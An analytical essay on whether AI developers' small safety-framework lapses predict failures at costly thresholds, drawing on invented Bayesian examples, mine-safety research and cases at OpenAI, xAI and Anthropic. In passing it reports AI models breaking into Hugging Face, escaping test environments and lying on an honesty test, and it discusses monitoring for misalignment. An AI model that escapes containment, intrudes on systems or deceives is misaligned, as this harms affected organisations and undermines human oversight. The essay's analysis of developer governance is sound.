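Developers also tend to miss cheap and expensive steps for different reasons. A company can easily forget a form, but it is unlikely to forget a rule that would stop a billion-dollar training run, because executives, lawyers and investors will all be watching. If it breaks that rule, it is probably because it does not want to bear the cost. A missed form is therefore evidence of how attentive a developer is, but much weaker evidence of what it is willing to pay.

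Suppose there are 300 developers, 100 of each kind in this table. All the rates are invented.

| Kind of developer | Misses a given low-stakes step | Breaks its framework at a costly threshold | Number out of 100 that miss the low-stakes step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorganised (weak process) | 40% | 30% | 40 |
| Selective (sorts by stakes) | 20% | 2% | 20 |
| Thorough | 2% | 2% | 2 |

Before anyone has seen a lapse, a randomly chosen developer has about an 11% chance (34 out of 300) of breaking its framework at a costly threshold. Of the 300 developers, 62 miss a single low-stakes step, and 40 of those 62 are disorganised. About 12 of the 62 would fail at the costly threshold, so missing the step raises a developer's predicted chance of failure to 20%, while completing it lowers the chance to 9%.

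The post's claim would be correct in this example, but one lapse is weak evidence that a developer will fail at a costly threshold. Four out of five developers that missed the small step would still follow their frameworks at the costly threshold. Nearly two-thirds of the failures there would come from developers that had completed the small step, because there are more of them.

A longer record is more useful. If outsiders see ten low-stakes steps, a developer that misses four has a 23% chance of failing at the costly threshold, compared with 2% for one that misses none. A developer that misses two has about a 10% chance, slightly lower than the estimate before outsiders saw its record, because two misses in ten is typical of a selective developer.

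These figures leave out patient opportunists, who in the economic models of reputation behave well until the stakes are high. Suppose we add 100 such developers, which miss only 2% of low-stakes steps but break their frameworks at half of all costly thresholds. The average chance that a developer breaks its framework at a costly threshold is then 21%, and it is still 21% after one low-stakes lapse. The lapse makes it more likely that the developer is disorganised and less likely that it is an opportunist, and these effects cancel out. Ten completed steps in a row would raise the chance to about 25%. The prediction therefore depends on patient opportunists being rare, which nobody has checked.

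### Why the cause of a lapse matters

Outsiders can make better predictions if they learn why the developer missed the step. The first three kinds of developer were disorganised, selective and thorough. Suppose that nine in ten lapses by disorganised developers happen because nobody was tracking the deadline, while nine in ten lapses by selective developers happen because someone decided that the step was unimportant. Suppose also that the rare lapses by thorough developers are split evenly between the two causes.

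The predicted chance of a costly failure is 28% if the developer missed the deadline because no one was tracking it, and 7% if the developer missed it deliberately. The 7% is lower than the prediction for a developer that completed the step, so a missed deadline can be a reason for more or less worry, depending on its cause.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024, which it used to improve its tests, is less worrying than the missing filters on its contractor platforms, which nobody noticed for eleven months.

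A deliberate lapse is reassuring only if the developer missed the step because it judged that the step mattered little for safety. If managers skipped it to protect a launch date, they gave way to a small commercial pressure, and the pressure at a costly threshold will be much greater. Every developer would rather give the reassuring explanation, so outsiders should give most weight to reasons that staff wrote down before they missed the step.

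### What mine inspections show

Mining offers a way to test part of the prediction. American mines have unusually good records because the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration inspects every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. Operators must also report injuries.

Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, compared mines' serious violations with their rates of traumatic injury, using records from 1983 to 2010. In small coal mines, injury rates increased roughly linearly with violations. In large mines and non-coal mines, the relationship was weak and inconsistent. They call this analysis exploratory and did not test whether violations in one period predict injuries in a later one.

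Violations were measured per hour that inspectors spent on site, because inspectors who search for longer find more. Unionised coal mines, for example, had fewer traumatic injuries and deaths than other coal mines, but their inspections were longer, more frequent and more intense, so a raw count of citations could make the safer mines look worse.

Injury reports can also mislead. The chance of a reported injury rose for several weeks or months after a regular inspection, then fell. Morantz and colleagues suggest that a visit may prompt workers to report minor injuries they would otherwise have ignored, or that workers may become less careful once the inspector has gone.

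*Enhancing severe injury surveillance* (Poplin et al., 2013) came closer to a real forecast. It used data from 1996 to 2006 to test whether bituminous coal mines with severe injuries in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. The odds of a death were about twice as high in those mines, after adjustment for the number of employees and whether the mine was underground (odds ratio 2.02, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.46). If a mine's usual chance of a death in a year were 1%, doubling the odds would raise it to about 2%, so about 98 of every 100 mines with severe injuries one year would have no death the next.

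However, unstable rock can cause both severe injuries and deaths in a mine whose managers follow every procedure. The study is therefore better evidence that smaller accidents predict larger ones than that missed procedures predict them.

Citations can also prevent accidents by prompting repairs. If an inspector cites a mine for a weak roof and the operator repairs it, the mine is safer than it was before the citation. Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014), in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, studied this effect with data from 2003 to 2010. Increased enforcement predicted a reduction in injuries that ranged from negligible to 18%, depending on the type of enforcement. The type and focus of the enforcement seemed to matter more than the number of citations or the size of the penalties. Similarly, an AI developer that has repaired its process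 after a lapse may be safer than one whose process nobody has examined.

In the newest of these studies, *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry*, Kelley and Roghanchi (2026) trained neural networks on each mine's history since 2010 to predict which kinds of accident and violation would occur in the next quarter. The networks predicted better than chance, especially for frequent kinds of incident, and did best on underground coal mines. Because they learned from past accidents as well as past violations, the result does not show how much the violations contributed to the predictions.

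Kelley and Roghanchi also note that over the past decade, reported accidents in American mining fell by about 230 a year while deaths rose by about one a year. Deaths are rare enough that chance could explain some of this difference, but the figures are still a reason not to treat fewer small failures as proof of fewer large ones.

The mining research modestly supports the idea that trouble at a site persists and sometimes gets worse. None of these studies tested the harder half of the prediction, that a mine that neglects small rules is also more likely to keep a profitable tunnel open when the rules say to close it.

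### OpenAI's disputed steps and expensive pauses

OpenAI offers the most material for testing the prediction on AI developers. On 5 February 2026 it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex along with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as its first at that level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

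OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months. The monitoring did not work in real time, and OpenAI conceded that the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use. The company also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test of that ability and relied on substitutes.

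The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the model had completed the full testing process, and that substitute tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

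The system card reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, which gives the critics some support. Working for a long time on an assigned task is different from sustaining a hidden plan, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. Still, a developer that exempts itself from a safeguard because a model lacks an ability should have a good test for that ability.

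Critics raised the safeguard again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use the exemption it had claimed in February. Other experts asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework calls for a halt to development. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about that threshold but promised a technical report after a review.

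If the critics are right both times, this is the closest AI has come to an example of one lapse predicting another. But both complaints concern the same safeguard, so they would show that OpenAI was slow to fix one problem, not that it habitually breaks rules.

The next allegation concerns a step that takes almost no effort. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for risks of cyberattack, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It published evaluations under that framework,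 but the Midas Project says they do not cover loss of control. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have failed only to publish them.

In the middle of this period, OpenAI also took some expensive steps. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it meant to deploy and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many research workloads related to Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

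A company that leaves four numbers out of a system card but stops its largest training run looks like the selective developer in the example, which is the best evidence against the prediction so far. The February dispute fits less well, because safeguards on internal use matter for safety and could slow the company's own research, and a selective developer should have had them ready.

The pauses also came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's conduct in August is weak evidence of what it would have done without a recent incident. After the break-in, regulators and journalists were watching, and another incident would have damaged the company far more than before. OpenAI did have a separate reason to pause, which was its finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and it told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

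### xAI's late framework and its honesty limit

xAI's record fits the prediction better. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months after its deadline, according to Gallagher. Writing a framework takes staff time but does not delay any product, so this was a missed low-stakes step.

The next step would have cost xAI more, because it would have had to delay or retrain Grok Code Fast 1 to keep to the new framework's limit on lying. xAI instead released the model and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, since they act more independently.

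So a late document was followed by a disputed release at moderate cost, which fits the prediction. However, xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the MASK honesty test, just inside its 50% limit. The company may have worked to meet its own rule, or it may have stopped improving the model as soon as it passed. The margin is also too thin to be convincing, because on a test with 1,000 independent questions, chance alone would typically move such a score by about 1.6 percentage points. The model's real rate of lying could easily be above 50%.

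### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents the announcement as a delay to a model's release and quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

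Amodei also disclosed earlier "costly delays". Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough, and had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to training, but Johnson points out that this delay followed a summer in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments.

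Anthropic's record is limited evidence against the prediction that a company that lapses at one release will also lapse at costly thresholds. It ran some tests late and others below standard in 2024, yet accepted expensive delays in 2026. But Amodei presents the delays as the company's own decision, and Anthropic had already dropped its general commitment to pause in version 3 of its policy. The delays show that Anthropic will bear some expense for safety when it sets the timing and length of a stop itself, but not that it would obey a rule requiring a longer stop at a worse time.

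Amodei also hopes to show other companies "by example that responsible practices are possible". That motive is respectable, but a delay that sets a public example has a benefit that a quiet delay lacks.

A critic might call version 3 a failure at a costly threshold, because Anthropic withdrew the rule when it expected compliance to become very burdensome. On that view, version 3 confirms the prediction, since Anthropic missed small steps and later abandoned a large one. Anthropic would call version 3 an open revision of a policy that it no longer thought wise, which would make it a counterexample.

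### Which promises sixteen companies kept

Another study covers more companies but does not follow them from one release to the next. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

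The average score was 53%, but companies differed widely. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This supports the idea that some companies are generally more reliable than others, but the members include some of the largest and richest companies on the list and had more staff to do the work and write it up.

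Companies also kept some promises better than others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and none received full marks. Even OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not get credit for reporting its model's limitations, which would have taken very little effort.

The scores allow a rough test of whether a company's record on other promises predicts its record on weight security, one of the harder ones, and the results are mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all among the top four companies overall, each met two of the three indicators for weight security. Microsoft and Meta each met 20 of the other 27 indicators, but Meta met none of the three on weight security, so their records elsewhere could not have predicted which of them would do better. Meta may have had less reason to secure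 its weights, since it published those of its main models.

The study measured public evidence, so a zero may mean only that a company kept its security arrangements private. The commitments were also vaguely worded. Two scorers working separately agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the team settled the rest by discussion. None of the commitments required a company to halt a training run.

### How little a handful of cases can support

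Most of the AI examples are cases that somebody noticed, which can make small lapses and serious failures look related when they aren't. Suppose that 20 of 100 releases include a missed small step, 10 include a serious failure, and the two are unrelated, so two releases have both. Outsiders normally discover one small lapse in six, but after a serious failure, investigators search the company's files and find all of them. Outsiders will then know of five small lapses, three from the 18 releases without a serious failure and two from the releases with one. Serious failures accompany 40% of the lapses they know about, although the true rate is 10%. California's investigation of OpenAI is a real example of such a search. It began after the Hugging Face break-in and led to allegations about many incidents that the company had not made public.

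The record of lapses also depends on how much developers disclose, so a developer that publishes almost nothing can appear to have none. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex relies heavily on admissions in OpenAI's own system card, and outsiders know about Anthropic's late tests because the company listed them.

Several of the alleged lapses may also not have been lapses. OpenAI denies the February and September allegations, and no court or regulator has ruled on them. In the example with three kinds of developer, an allegation with an even chance of being true should raise the chance of a costly failure from 11% to about 15%, rather than to the 20% that would follow from a confirmed lapse.

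Costly thresholds are rarer still. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which reached a level where OpenAI's published rules called for a halt. OpenAI had already paused some of the work before it confirmed the finding. A researcher would need roughly 160 costly thresholds at developers with an earlier lapse, and 160 at developers without one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 9% at the usual standard of statistical significance.

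On current evidence, a low-stakes lapse is a small reason to expect more lapses later, and a stronger one if nobody at the company noticed it or if the company has not fixed the cause. It does not support a confident forecast about any one developer, and neither does a costly step that a company took voluntarily or just after an incident.

### A record that could settle the question

To test the prediction properly, someone would have to keep a register of every step each developer has promised, including the many it completes on time. Each entry would give the due date, the completion date and the version of the framework in force when the developer made the promise, so that a lapse would stay on record even if the framework were later revised. Staff would estimate beforehand how burdensome compliance would be, and would record the reason for any departure before they knew the outcome.

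The register would need a standard way to classify causes, like the one mine inspectors already use. Yorio and colleagues describe how inspectors grade the operator's negligence for each citation as low, moderate, high or reckless disregard, considering whether the violation was deliberate and whether the operator knew or should have known about it. An AI auditor could use similar grades to separate forgotten deadlines from deliberate choices, and choices made for safety from those made to protect a launch.

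Many current promises are too vague for such a register. If a framework says that a developer "may consider" a pause, nobody can count a decision to continue as a lapse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks from 8% to 34% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. They found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether developers had kept them. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

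Independent people would also have to keep the register and examine every developer equally closely, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving outside evaluators, including METR, what Johnson describes as "employee-like access" to its models. To keep the register, evaluators would need similar access to deadlines and internal decisions, and other developers would have to agree to the same terms.

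Waiting for 320 costly thresholds would take so long that the answer might be of little use. Researchers could learn sooner from moderately burdensome steps, such as a one-week delay after a failed check. If ten developers each faced eight of these a year, the register would reach 320 in four years. A reliable answer would take longer, because steps at the same company are not independent. The prediction would gain support if developers that had forgotten easy steps later skipped the one-week delays more often than developers that had postponed easy steps for a recorded safety reason.
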